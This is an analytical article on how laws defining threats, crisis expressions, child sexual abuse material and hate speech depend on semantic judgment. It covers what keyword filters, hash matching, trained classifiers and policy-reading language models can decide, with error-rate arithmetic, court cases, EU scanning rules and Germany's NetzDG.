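# Legal definitions that require semantic judgment from machine classifiers

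## What the law asks a classifier to decide

Many laws oblige companies to find online content that the law defines by its meaning, such as credible threats, incitement to hatred, or sexualised images of children. These definitions are semantic standards, because they depend on what content means in context and not on its exact words or bytes. No staff could read everything on a large platform, so content is first reviewed by a classifier, a model that assigns it to a category, usually by giving it a score. Legislators wrote most of these definitions for judges and juries, who hear evidence, whereas a classifier often has only a few lines of text.

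California's AB 1988, a 2026 bill on companion chatbots, would require operators (the companies that make the chatbots available) to monitor conversations for any "credible crisis expression". The bill had passed the Assembly but not its Senate committees by July. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026) defines the term as a user's statement that "reasonably indicates, as determined through contextual analysis rather than keyword detection alone", an intent or desire to harm themselves or others. The definition therefore restricts the detection method, since an operator could use a word list only alongside something that analyses the context. The bill does not define contextual analysis.

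### Elements, rules and standards

Lawyers break an offence into elements, and a conviction requires all of them. The *Illegal Content Judgements Guidance* (2026), written by the British communications regulator Ofcom for companies covered by the Online Safety Act 2023, sorts these into the person's conduct, their state of mind (the mental element, most often intent, recklessness, dishonesty or knowledge) and any defence. Under the Act, a post is illegal content when the company has reasonable grounds to infer the conduct and the mental element, and no reasonable grounds to infer a defence. This is a lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

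In one California criminal threat case, the jury had to find that the defendant threatened to kill the victim, did so orally, and meant the words as a threat (California Courts of Appeal, 2016). The threat also had to be "so clear, immediate, unconditional, and specific" that the victim understood a serious intention and an immediate prospect that the threat would be carried out. The victim had to have felt sustained and reasonable fear. In another case, the Supreme Court of California quoted the same standard jury instruction with a further requirement, that the defendant meant the statement to reach the victim.

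A classifier reading a single message could certainly find the threatening words and most of what makes the threat clear and specific. It would have to infer intent. The victim's fear is not in the message, because it depends on what another person felt afterwards. A frightened reply would help show that fear, and a complaint might too. Ofcom accepts that a user's report can give grounds to infer alarm or distress in a harassment case, but warns that some reports are malicious.

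AB 1988 would create a duty for operators rather than a crime, and its definition has fewer requirements. The statement does not have to frighten anyone or reach its target, and a desire to do harm is enough. A message can therefore trigger the duty even if its sender could not be convicted for it.

All these definitions are standards in the lawyer's sense. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguished rules from standards by when their content is decided. Legislators decide what a rule requires before people act, and courts decide what a standard requires afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at excessive speed is a standard. Rules cost more to write but less to interpret and apply, so a rule is usually the better choice when the same situation comes up very often. Kaplow treated complexity as a separate matter,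 so a list of forty thousand forbidden phrases is still a rule, even though it is extremely complicated.

Any simple rule about words catches innocent people and misses guilty ones, so legislators write a standard for online threats, even though large platforms face the question so often that a rule would otherwise make sense. The platform then has to write the rule itself. Long before any court looks at a case, someone at the company turns a word like "credible" into labelled examples or a page of instructions and picks a cut-off. Ofcom even lets a company skip the legal question if its own terms of use prohibit more than the law does, because applying those terms properly satisfies the takedown duty. That is easier for the company, but some users have lawful posts taken down.

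### Four methods of detection

A keyword filter compares a message with a list of words or phrases, so people exercise judgment when they write the list, not when the filter checks a message. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), prepared with ROOST, a group that builds open safety tools, says that such rules work well for clear-cut cases but can struggle with satire, coded language and fine policy boundaries.

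Hash matching computes a digital fingerprint of a file and checks it against the fingerprints of files that people have already judged. OpenAI uses it to detect known child sexual abuse material (CSAM), with a vetted library from the child-safety organisation Thorn. The method suits CSAM because Ofcom treats a re-shared copy as still illegal, whereas for most other offences the legality of each new copy depends on the likely state of mind of the person sharing it. For example, a hateful post can have the same fingerprint as a copy that a victim includes in a complaint.

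To train a classifier, people label thousands of messages as violating or acceptable, and training adjusts the model until its scores reproduce the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such a classifier never has access to the policy behind the labels. It learns whatever patterns separate the two groups of messages. If the law changes, people have to relabel the examples and retrain the model.

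A large language model with a written policy processes the definition and the message together and returns a decision, with reasons if the operator wants them. The OpenAI guide recommends a policy in four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and does not violate the policy, and short examples of both. It advises against words like "generally" and "usually", which cause confusion, and suggests a length of 400 to 600 tokens, or very roughly 300 to 450 words. Ofcom's chapter on threats, abuse and harassment is 27 pages long, so anyone who condenses it into a policy of that length is interpreting the law, even if they are not a lawyer.

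The fourth method, a contextual model, looks like the obvious way to satisfy AB 1988. It is a classifier that reads a message together with the text and circumstances around it, so even a capable language model is not doing contextual analysis if it receives only a single line.

It is also slower and more expensive. OpenAI reported that safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total computing power in some launches. It also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples could still outperform its policy-reading models, though that finding dates from October 2025 and covers two fairly small models. Companies therefore combine methods. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching and blocklists, with human review of flagged content.

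### Scores and errors

A trained classifier typically gives each message a score, say between 0 and 1, and the operator picks a threshold, the score above which the system treats the message as a threat. A false positive is a harmless message that the system flags. A false negative is a real threat that it lets through. Raising the threshold generally buys fewer of the former at the price of more of the latter. Suppose that 100,000 messages include 100 real threats, and that a classifier produces these invented counts:

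| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Other messages | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,079 | 98,921 | 100,000 |

Recall, the share of real threats that the system flags, is 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate, the share of harmless messages that it flags, is 999 of 99,900, or 1%. Precision, the share of flagged messages that are real threats, is 80 of 1,079, or about 7%, so a moderator reviewing the flagged messages would see twelve or thirteen false alarms for every real threat.

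The reason is the base rate, the share of messages that are threats, which is 0.1% here. If one message in ten were a threat, the same classifier's precision would rise to about 90%. Overall accuracy is close to useless at low base rates. The classifier in the table gets 98.98% of messages right, but a program that never flagged anything would get 99.9%.

Base rates are normally low. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) contrasts hundreds of millions of safe interactions a day with "much rarer cases" that call for caution. *AB 1988* (2026), a bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cites an estimate from OpenAI's data that roughly 560,000 weekly users may show signs of emergencies related to psychosis or mania. The estimate counts users rather than messages and doesn't measure threats, but it suggests how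 much work even a rare category can create.

A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the messages it scores at 0.8 really are threats. Calibration depends on the base rate. If a classifier is well calibrated on a test set where half the messages are threats, a score of 0.8 there means odds of 4 to 1 in favour. On live traffic with one threat per 999 other messages, the same evidence gives odds of 4 to 999, or a probability of about 0.4%. An operator who reads that 0.8 as "80% likely" overestimates the probability by a factor of about 200.

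Combining methods also affects recall. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small classifiers set for high recall, and passes only the messages they flag to the reasoning model. The reasoning model cannot recover messages that the small classifier misses, so if the small classifier catches 90% of the relevant messages and the reasoning model recognises 90% of those, together they catch 81%.

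### Four test messages

The following messages are invented, and each is difficult in its own way.

- The leftovers message: "I'm going to kill my brother, he ate my leftovers again."
- The novelist's draft: "You have until Friday. After that I come to your house, and nobody will find what's left." A novelist has asked a chatbot to make a villain's speech colder.
- The rifle message: "I'm going to Mark Ellis's house on 12 June and I'm taking the rifle."
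- The quoted slur: "He called me a ... in front of the whole office", with the slur written out by the person it was aimed at.

Hash matching contributes nothing to any of them, since all four are fresh text and it finds only copies.

A keyword filter that lists "kill" flags the leftovers message. A trained classifier probably scores it low if its labelled training examples included this sort of exaggeration. A language model should easily recognize it as harmless. Ofcom gives sarcastic threats and joking threats between friends as examples where context points away from an offence. A frightened reply from the brother, or a record of earlier violence, would change the answer. Without something like that, a message like this is nearly always harmless.

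The novelist's draft gets past the keyword filter because no single word in it is alarming. A trained classifier that receives only the speech will probably score it high, and better writing is likely to raise the score. A language model gets it right if its input includes the request about the villain. But a user can invent a villain to get help with a real threat, so settling the case would require knowing whether a manuscript exists, whether the "you" is a living person and whether the author means to send it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) gives as a reason for human review that automated systems may pick up signals of concern "without fully capturing intent or nuance".

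The rifle message is the hardest of the four. A filter that lists "rifle" flags it, but also flags many messages from hunters. A trained classifier may give it a middling score because the tone is calm. A language model can detect that the message names a person, a date and a weapon and mentions no violence, but from the text alone it should return "cannot tell". If Ellis lent the sender the rifle, this is an errand. If the sender has spent three months writing about what Ellis did to him, it may be a plan to kill. The deciding facts are in other messages, perhaps in other conversations. In rare, high-risk cases, OpenAI now has a model write short "safety summaries" that make such facts available in later conversations. These help, but they require the system to retain more of what people tell it, and Ofcom instructs companies to process only as much personal data as the judgment needs. The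 legal answer also varies with the law. A user who types this sentence to a chatbot has not threatened Ellis under the Californian jury instruction, since nothing suggests that the user meant it to reach Ellis. The same sentence could still be a credible crisis expression under AB 1988.

When a victim quotes a slur to complain about it, a keyword filter flags the victim's post. A trained classifier may do the same if its examples of abuse contained the word and its acceptable examples contained few complaints about abuse. A language model can detect from the grammar that the speaker is reporting the word, but the text doesn't establish who is posting it. If the man who used the slur reposts the complaint to mock it, the post may be abusive even though the text is unchanged. Ofcom would have the company consider his state of mind, not the original author's.

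These cases combine three questions that are better kept apart, and AB 1988 addresses each in a different phrase or clause. "Intent or desire to harm" concerns what the words mean, which is hard to determine for the quoted slur and the leftovers message. "Reasonably indicates" concerns how sure the operator must be, but it does not specify whether the rifle message qualifies at a probability of 10% or only at 60%. The third question is who checks the detections. After a second detection within 72 hours, the chatbot would have to stop conversing until a human moderator had reviewed the expression in context, and the moderator would have to record the basis for the next step. The operator would also report its detections each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. These checks apply only to messages the system has flagged, so nobody would review the 20 threats it missed in the table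 above.

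## Known and new material: the precedent of child sexual abuse law

Lawmakers have longer experience with machine detection of child sexual abuse than of any other content, and the law treats three detection tasks differently according to how much judgment each requires. Known material is a file that somebody has already examined and listed, so a computer only has to recognise a copy. New material is an image that nobody has examined, so a classifier has to estimate whether it meets the legal definition. In solicitation, usually called grooming, an adult wins a child's trust for sexual purposes through conversation, and many of the messages may look ordinary on their own. The crisis expressions in AB 1988 are most like solicitation because their meaning can also depend on what came before.

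Matching is the easiest of these tasks, but on some services it finds almost nothing. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), on voluntary scanning in the EU, includes figures from Yubo, a social app for teenagers and young adults. Yubo suspended 7,720 EU accounts in 2023: 2 for sharing known CSAM, 938 for sharing new CSAM and 6,780 for soliciting or sexually exploiting a child.

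### The American duty to report

American law does not require companies to monitor users or search for this material. Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers*, 18 U.S.C. § 2258A, a provider with "actual knowledge" of an apparent violation of the child pornography statutes must report it as soon as reasonably possible. Reports go to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). An older version, the U.S. Code's *Reporting of child pornography by electronic communication service providers*, required only "knowledge" of facts from which a violation "is apparent". In 2024 Congress added the enticement of minors to the offences that providers must report, so the duty now covers conversations as well as images.

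Because the law requires companies to report "apparent" violations, they do not have to decide whether anyone is guilty. A large provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first failure, while a separate section protects providers from most lawsuits over the reports they make. A moderator who is unsure about an image therefore has good reason to report it.

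Most large companies scan voluntarily, and scanning gives them the knowledge that triggers the duty. The statute doesn't define actual knowledge. An employee who has looked at an image clearly has it, but the term is much harder to apply to a classifier's score of 0.8 on an image that no employee has opened.

### When an image of a child is illegal

Federal law defines child pornography as a visual depiction of a minor engaged in "sexually explicit conduct". The term covers sexual acts, which a viewer can usually recognise, and also the "lascivious exhibition" of the genitals, anus or pubic area. Nudity alone does not meet the definition, so most family pictures of a child in the bath are legal.

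In *United States v. Dost* (1986), a federal district court in California listed six factors for deciding whether an image is lascivious:

1. whether its focal point is the child's genital area;
2. whether the setting is sexually suggestive;
3. whether the pose is unnatural, or the clothing inappropriate for the child's age;
4. whether the child is clothed, partly clothed or nude;
5. whether the image suggests coyness or willingness;
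6. whether the maker intended or designed it to elicit a sexual response in the viewer.

An image need not meet all of them, and the court looked at the overall content.

A classifier can probably measure the focal point and the degree of undress about as well as a person can. Assessing the setting, pose and clothing requires a judgment about what is normal for a child of that age. The sixth factor concerns the purpose of someone who is usually outside the frame. Evidence of that purpose tends to be in the messages sent with the picture or in the rest of the folder, which an image classifier does not receive.

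Judges disagree about that factor too. In *United States v. Amirault* (1999), the First Circuit warned against judging an image by its effect on a particular viewer, because a deviant's reaction could then make an innocuous catalogue pornographic. The D.C. Circuit went further in *United States v. Hillie* (2022), rejecting the Dost factors and holding that the conduct shown must itself express sexual desire, whatever the person behind the camera wanted. Other federal courts have continued to use the factors. A company with one classifier for the whole country therefore has to pick a reading, and given the penalties it will presumably pick the broader one.

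The shorter definition in European law raises the same difficulty. Directive 2011/93/EU covers any depiction of a child's sexual organs "for primarily sexual purposes", and that purpose may not be visible in the picture.

### What a hash match proves

Someone has already made this judgment about known material, and a match applies it to each new copy. American appeals courts have disagreed about how strong a match is as evidence. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not companies, so police may repeat a private search without a warrant as long as they learn nothing beyond what the private party already knew.

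In *United States v. Miller* (2020), Google's system matched two email attachments to its list of known files and reported them. No Google employee had opened Miller's copies, though employees had viewed the same images when adding them to the list. A detective then opened the attachments without a warrant. The Sixth Circuit upheld this, reasoning that the match made it virtually certain what the detective would find.

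The Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result in *United States v. Wilson* (2021), on four attachments that Google had matched and reported in the same way. Google had passed on little more than a general category of abuse, and the agent learned what the files showed by opening them. The court held that it made no difference that an employee had once viewed somebody else's copy, because the privacy interest at stake was Wilson's in his own files. The Second Circuit agreed in 2024, but it allowed the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

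The courts in *Miller* and *Wilson* disagreed about whether a match can substitute for a person viewing the file. Neither decision depended on whether the technology had found a true copy. Even the Sixth Circuit's reasoning in *Miller* seems to fail for new material, because no person has viewed any copy, and a high classifier score is a prediction of what a viewer would conclude.

Under the US Take It Down Act of 2025, the person depicted and the platform's staff judge whether an image qualifies for removal, and software only has to find duplicates. The Act covers intimate images of adults and children that are published without consent, including realistic AI forgeries. Once the person depicted sends a request, the platform has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to remove "any known identical copies". Platforms have had to offer this process since May 2026.

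The wording covers less than the technology can detect. Perceptual hashing recognises images after cropping, resizing or filtering, but a cropped copy is arguably not identical. A second forgery of the same person, generated a minute later, is certainly not identical, so the victim has to send another request.

### European conditions for scanning messages

In the EU, companies need an exception from privacy law to scan private messages. Since December 2020 the ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of communications, has applied to messaging apps and webmail. Regulation (EU) 2021/1232 lifted two of the directive's articles for providers that chose to scan for child sexual abuse. Article 3(1) sets the conditions, several of which directly concern detection.

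Under point (b), tools that scan text must not be able to deduce the substance of the communication and may only detect patterns that point to possible abuse. Point (e) requires technology to be "sufficiently reliable", meaning that it limits the rate of errors to the maximum extent possible, and requires providers to correct the consequences of occasional errors without delay. It sets no numerical limit on errors, though Ofcom has since consulted on minimum accuracy standards for the equivalent British powers. Point (f) restricts solicitation tools to key indicators and objective risk factors, such as an age difference and the likely involvement of a child.

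Point (g) requires providers to ensure human oversight in general. A person must also confirm new material and suspected solicitation before the provider reports them, since in these categories the machine has to judge content. This requirement does not apply to known material, so a company can report a hash match that nobody has looked at.

The risk factors in point (f) are grounds for suspicion but fall well short of the offence. Under the 2011 directive, solicitation requires an adult to propose a meeting with a child below the age of consent, for the purpose of a sexual offence, and then to take material steps towards that meeting. Detecting a large age gap and a probable child establishes very little of this. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2023), the first on the regulation, describes how such tools work. They rate a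 conversation on a series of characteristics and combine the ratings into a probability of grooming. Each company sets its own threshold for sending conversations to human reviewers.

Point (b) fits badly with that approach, and worse with newer ones. Thorn's text classifier scores messages for their connection with sexual extortion or the sharing of CSAM, which is already close to deducing their substance. A large language model that reads a whole conversation to work out what an adult wants from a child is closer still. But detection would be poor without the conversation. EDRi (2023), a European digital rights group that opposes the scanning, acknowledges that grooming detection often depends critically on context and may need the message history. The European Commission lists these tools but explicitly declines to interpret the regulation, leaving open whether they comply.

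### Detection orders, and what happened in 2026

The European Commission meant the 2021 regulation to be temporary. In May 2022 it proposed a permanent law under which a court or an independent authority could order a service to scan. It describes these orders as a last resort for services where other measures have not reduced the risk enough.

The proposal has separate conditions for each kind of material, and they get stricter as detection gets harder. Except on live-streaming services, an authority could order scanning for new images only after an order for known images had produced a significant number of reports. Orders on solicitation would last at most 12 months rather than 24, and would apply only to conversations in which one user is a child. The EU's data protection authorities, the EDPB and EDPS, objected that the grounds for an order rested on vague notions such as "likelihood"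 and "appreciable extent". EDRi objected that the new EU centre receiving the reports would filter out only manifestly unfounded ones before passing the rest to the police.

Governments have since moved away from compulsory scanning. In November 2025 the Council, which represents them, adopted a position that would make voluntary scanning permanent. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament, called it a "Trojan Horse" for warrantless mass surveillance (Euronews, 2025). By June 2026, according to *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026), the Council wanted voluntary scanning of all users, while Parliament wanted compulsory scanning of suspects.

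Meanwhile, the temporary regulation expired on 3 April 2026 after Parliament rejected an extension on 26 March, according to Europalov's *Kommunikasjonsverndirektivet* (2026), a Norwegian legal information page. Providers then had no EU exception to rely on for well over three months. In July the Council tried again, and Parliament voted to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages from the rules, whether the encryption is already in place or comes later, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026). The Council accepted the amendments on 23 July, as the Council of the EU's *Written procedure* (2026) records.

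The new Regulation (EU) 2026/1881 runs until 3 April 2028. Its recitals repeat the older conditions, including the ban on deducing substance and the reference to age difference, and still set no maximum error rate. Negotiations on the permanent law were continuing in July.

### What the published error figures measure

Providers that rely on the exception have to publish their errors each year, and the Commission has compiled the results in two reports. The figures are not comparable, although they look it. Most of those below come from the two reports. The Commission used the 88% figure in 2022 to support its proposal.

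| Tool or provider | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA, known images | 1 in 50 billion | Estimated rate of false matches, from testing |
| Google, hash matching | 1.14% (2023), 0.54% (2024) | Share of flagged items that reviewers did not confirm as CSAM |
| Thorn, image classifier | 99% | Precision at one possible threshold |
| LinkedIn, late 2021 | 31 of 75 | Share of suspected files that reviewers confirmed |
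| Meta, all tools | 0.32% (2023), 0.12% (2024) | Share of items acted on that Meta restored after appeals |
| Microsoft, solicitation | 88% | Precision: share of flagged conversations that reviewers confirmed |
| Yubo, solicitation | 80% (2023), 87% (2024) | Precision, in the same sense |
| Research on grooming detection | up to 92% | Accuracy: share of all test cases that the model classified correctly |

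Google's figure covers the whole process, including errors in the list, whereas PhotoDNA's covers only matching. If Google's tools match as reliably as PhotoDNA, Google would have had to scan about 900 billion files in 2023 for matching errors alone to produce the 18 items its reviewers rejected. Microsoft processed 11.7 billion items worldwide that year. Most of the 18 were more likely true copies of files that did not belong on the list, or that reviewers judged differently the second time. The European Commission mentions two causes of this kind: the lack of a common set of hashes confirmed as illegal in the EU, and different legal definitions in the EU and the US.

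Meta's percentages are reversal rates, which count an error only if the user appealed and won. A detection counts as correct if the user abandons the account or is too embarrassed to dispute such an accusation. Meta restored about 4.6% of the items that users appealed in 2023, but that sample is also biased, since innocent users are presumably more likely to appeal.

The classifier figures depend on the threshold. In 2022 the Commission cited a threshold at which 99.9% of the images that Thorn's classifier flagged were CSAM, but at that threshold the classifier found only 80% of the CSAM in the test data. An infographic by the European Commission (2023) has the line "Accuracy rate of existing technologies can reach 99.9%", which omits that a fifth of the material might go undetected. Both of the Commission's reports also treat Thorn's 99% precision as equivalent to a 0.1% false positive rate.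 The two figures can both be true only if at least one file in eleven is CSAM, whereas Microsoft identified CSAM in 0.00027% of the items it processed.

The evidence on detecting solicitation is thin. Microsoft had cautioned that its 88% came from a single English-language technique trained on a small set of past cases, and had advised against relying on it in EU policy. *Presentation of Findings* (2021), a briefing by researchers to Parliament's negotiators in January 2021, had already rated Microsoft's Project Artemis as not "sufficiently reliable". Yubo's 87% is better evidence because it comes from live use, but it is one company's report about one app, and the company's own moderators decided which flags were right. At that rate, for every 100 conversations flagged, moderators opened 13 that gave them no reason to act. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2023) concluded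 that the technology is accurate for known material and substantially less accurate for new material and grooming, and the later figures give little reason to revise that.

No provider in either report published its recall. The regulation requires providers to report only false positives, so a company can improve its published record by raising the threshold and missing more abuse.

### A photograph for the doctor

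In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. The doctor prescribed antibiotics. Two days later Google disabled the father's account, and it reported him to NCMEC. The police investigated and found that no crime had occurred, but Google refused to restore the account. Kashmir Hill reported the case in the *New York Times* in 2022.

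Hash matching could not have flagged a photograph that had just been taken. A classifier for new material easily could, because the picture shows an undressed child and centres on the affected area, the two Dost factors that software measures best. The setting, a bed at home, is ambiguous, so the judgment depends on why the father took the picture, and nothing in a photo backup indicates that.

The nurse's message would have cleared the father. A contextual model with access to it would probably have recognised a medical picture, although an abuser could invent a medical pretext just as a stalker can claim to be writing a novel. In the EU, a provider that used the message this way would breach the rule against deducing the substance of text, which protects the father's privacy but also excludes this evidence.

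Human review is the other safeguard. The European rules would have required a person to confirm the image before the provider reported it, and Google says its staff also review newly found material. But a reviewer who receives only the image has no more evidence than the classifier had. People know from experience what children's illnesses look like, which helps more when a rash is visible. If the reviewer wrongly confirms the image and adds it to the list of known files, every later copy will match, and the provider can report it without another review.

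A mistake like this one would also be missing from the published figures. Google counts a flag as an error when its reviewers reject it, and here a reviewer would have confirmed the flag. Meta counts decisions it reverses on appeal, and here the appeal failed. Neither calculation takes the police's conclusion into account.

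## Manifest illegality: the precedent of hate speech law

Hate speech law cannot rely on a list of known files, because the same sentence can be a crime at a rally and lawful in a history lesson or a court report. European legislators who wanted platforms to remove hate speech quickly therefore had to decide how much legal judgment to require of companies. They have usually required fast removal only where the illegality is evident, or "manifest".

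### The elements of incitement to hatred

Section 130 is Germany's main provision against hate speech. Under subsection 1, in the wording of the *German Criminal Code*, prosecutors have to prove four things:

- The target was a national, racial, religious or ethnic group, a section of the population, or an individual because of membership in one of these.
- The speaker incited hatred against the target, called for violent or arbitrary measures against it, or violated human dignity by insulting, maliciously maligning or defaming it.
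- The manner of the statement was suited to disturbing the public peace.
- The speaker acted intentionally.

The target is the easiest of these for software to identify, but courts have still had to interpret it. In 2020 an appeals court in Cologne ruled that women are a segment of the population. The wording has also changed. According to *Revising section 130 of the Criminal Code*, an article by the German anti-discrimination organisation BUG, the original subsection mentioned only segments of the population, not individuals, and EU law then obliged Germany to cover individual members of a group.

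The other elements are harder. German courts read the violation of human dignity narrowly, as an attack that denies people the right to live as equals in the community, so most insults fall short of it. Many statements are also ambiguous, and the Federal Constitutional Court has held since the 1990s that a court may not convict on one reading unless it gives convincing reasons for excluding the lawful ones. A classifier that rates the hateful reading 70% likely will flag the post at any threshold below 70%, while a court that cannot exclude the lawful reading has to acquit.

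Subsection 3 covers publicly approving of, denying or downplaying the Nazi genocide in a manner suited to disturbing the peace. A word list is not enough to identify these offences, even though deniers repeat the same claims, because the code exempts teaching, research, art and reporting, and a textbook chapter on denial contains the same sentences.

*Council Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA* (Council of the European Union, 2008) requires EU member states to punish anyone who intentionally and publicly incites violence or hatred against a group, or a member of a group, defined by race, colour, religion, descent or national or ethnic origin. They must also punish anyone who publicly condones, denies or grossly trivialises genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes against such a group, when this is done in a way likely to incite violence or hatred.

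The decision lets member states limit the offences to conduct that is likely to disturb public order, or that is threatening, abusive or insulting. They may also limit the denial offence to crimes that a court has established in a final decision. The EU decision's list of characteristics omits sex and sexual orientation, which some countries have added. A post can therefore be criminal in one member state and legal in another, so a company with a single European classifier faces the same choice as one dealing with the divided American courts.

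### The Rabat factors

International law has a more detailed test. Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. Experts at a series of UN workshops that ended in Rabat in 2012 proposed six factors for deciding when such speech is serious enough to be a crime. The UN Human Rights Council (2013) published them as the Rabat Plan of Action. A statement must satisfy all six, according to a summary by Faith4Rights (2022), a UN programme on religion and human rights.

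| Factor | What the court considers | Where a platform might find it |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The social and political situation at the time | Mostly in the news, outside the platform |
| Speaker | Standing with the audience | Account data, if the account is genuine |
| Intent | Whether the speaker meant to incite; recklessness is not enough | Nowhere directly |
| Content and form | How direct and provocative the speech is, its style and arguments | The post |
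| Extent | Reach, frequency, size of the audience and its means to act | View counts, once the post has spread |
| Likelihood | A reasonable probability of action against the group | Nowhere, since it is a forecast |

Only one of the six factors concerns the words themselves. Suppose somebody posts "Time we cleaned this street up" above a photograph of a hostel for asylum seekers. The post is about litter if its author organises litter picks, but it may well satisfy all six factors if the author leads a local far-right group and a crowd is standing outside the hostel that evening. A keyword filter would find nothing in either case. A contextual model with the photograph, the author's earlier posts and the local news could probably tell them apart, though few platforms would assemble all that information for one post.

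The likelihood factor also makes this test harder to meet than section 130. German prosecutors need to show only that the speech was suited to disturbing the peace, whereas the UN Human Rights Council text calls for a fairly direct causal link to action. A model that correctly applied one test would misjudge a fair number of cases under the other.

### Germany's 24 hours

Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 (NetzDG) made evident illegality central to platforms' duty to remove content. The largest platforms had already promised to remove most illegal posts within 24 hours of a report. When the youth protection body jugendschutz.net checked how they handled complaints from ordinary users in early 2017, YouTube deleted 90% of the criminal content, Facebook 39% and Twitter 1%, according to the German Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection's *Draft Act improving law enforcement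 on social networks* (2017).

The Bundestag's *Act improving law enforcement on social networks* (2017) applied to networks with at least two million registered users in Germany. It covered about twenty offences, from incitement to hatred to ordinary insult. A complaint started the clock:

- The network had to remove manifestly unlawful content within 24 hours.
- It had to remove all other unlawful content as a rule within seven days.
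- It could take longer if the decision depended on whether a factual claim was false, or on other facts, or if it referred the case to a recognised self-regulation body.

In its notes to the draft, the German Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection defined content as manifestly unlawful if establishing that it is unlawful requires no "substantive testing". It considered 24 hours reasonable because such content does not require an extensive examination. The seven days were supposed to keep networks from deleting difficult posts under time pressure.

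A call to burn down a mosque with the congregation inside is manifestly unlawful. "These people don't belong here" is not, and a court might well find it lawful. Somebody had to examine each post to find out which kind it was, and the 24-hour limit for manifestly unlawful posts ran from the complaint. In effect, a network had one day to decide whether the 24-hour or the seven-day limit applied.

Before fining a network for leaving up a post, the authorities were supposed to ask a judge whether the post was unlawful. The ministry expected fewer than 100 such requests a year and at least 500,000 complaints, so judges would have seen at most one complaint in 5,000. In *Germany* (2017), the free speech organisation ARTICLE 19 objected that this judicial oversight did nothing about over-blocking. That seems right, since no judge would see a lawful post that the network had removed. The Act allowed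 fines of up to €50 million for companies but had no fine for removing too much.

### The French objection

France's parliament adopted a harsher version, the Avia law, in May 2020, and more than 60 senators then referred it to the Constitutional Council (see Library of Congress' *France* (2020)). The Council struck down its main provisions on 18 June, before the law could take effect. Breyer's *French law on illegal content online ruled unconstitutional* includes an English translation of the decision.

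Part of the law let officials order the removal of terrorist content or CSAM within one hour. The Council objected that officials alone decided what was illegal, and that the content did not have to be manifestly illegal. A host also had no time to get a court decision before it had to comply.

The provision on hate speech did have the manifest illegality limit, and the Council rejected that too. Platforms had 24 hours to remove manifestly unlawful content that a user had reported, on pain of a €250,000 fine. The Council gave these reasons:

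- No judge was involved before removal, and the platform had to examine everything that anybody reported, however much there was.
- The platform had to check each post against every listed offence, not just the one in the complaint. Some offences are legally technical, and press offences in particular may require an assessment of context.
- Given those difficulties, and the risk of many unfounded reports, 24 hours was "extremely short".
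- The law did not make clear when a platform that had made an honest mistake would escape liability.
- The fine applied to each failure, starting with the first.

The Council held that these provisions together could only encourage platforms to remove whatever users reported, "whether or not it is manifestly unlawful". Limiting a law to evident cases may therefore fail to protect lawful speech if a company is fined for every post it wrongly leaves up but not for those it wrongly removes. The German law was milder on several of these points, with a seven-day period, self-regulation bodies and fines for faulty procedures instead of single mistakes, but it had the same basic asymmetry.

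### Did NetzDG cause over-removal?

The Council was making a prediction about incentives. By then the German law had been running for more than two years, and networks with more than 100 complaints a year had to publish half-yearly reports. Counter Extremism Project's *Germany's NetzDG* (2019), a study it produced with the think tank CEPS, compiled the first reports, for January to June 2018:

| Platform | Items reported | Share removed or blocked |
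|---|---|---|
| Twitter | about 265,000 | 11% |
| YouTube | about 215,000 | 27% |
| Facebook | 1,704 | 21% |

Twitter and YouTube together received almost as many complaints in six months as the ministry had expected from all networks in a year. Facebook received very few because users had trouble finding its complaint form. In 2019 the Federal Office of Justice fined the company €2 million over an incomplete report.

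The study concluded that the law had not pushed platforms into removing posts before reviewing them. The figures support that much, since a company that deleted whatever users reported would have a removal rate near 100%, and these companies left up between 73% and 89%. But the rates don't show whether the removed posts were unlawful. If half of YouTube's removals were lawful posts, the table would look the same. The Act required networks to report on nine things, including staff training and the speed of their decisions, but not wrongful removals. The rates also can't be compared with the 90%, 39% and 1% from before the law, because those were shares of content already judged criminal, whereas the later ones are shares of everything that users complained about.

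Estimating over-removal requires recovering deleted posts and assessing them. For *Preventing "Torrents of Hate" or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024), the think tank The Future of Free Speech collected comments from large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in Germany, France and Sweden, checked later which had disappeared, and had lawyers assess samples of those under national law. In Germany, 99.7% of the deleted Facebook comments and 98.9% of the deleted YouTube comments were legal. In France, the figures were 92.1% and 87.5%.

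These numbers, though startling, are weak evidence against NetzDG. A comment can disappear because the platform, the page's owner or its own author deleted it, and outside researchers cannot tell which. Much of what platforms delete breaks their own rules on spam or abuse, which they are free to enforce against legal comments. The best comparison in the study is with Sweden, which had no law like NetzDG. There, 94.6% of the deleted comments were legal on both platforms. The German share was four or five percentage points higher, which could be due to the law or to differences in the pages, the users or the lawyers.

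The evidence suggests that the legal category of manifestly unlawful content played a fairly small part in removal decisions. YouTube checked reported posts against its worldwide guidelines first and based most of its removals on them.

### Content equivalent to what a court has judged

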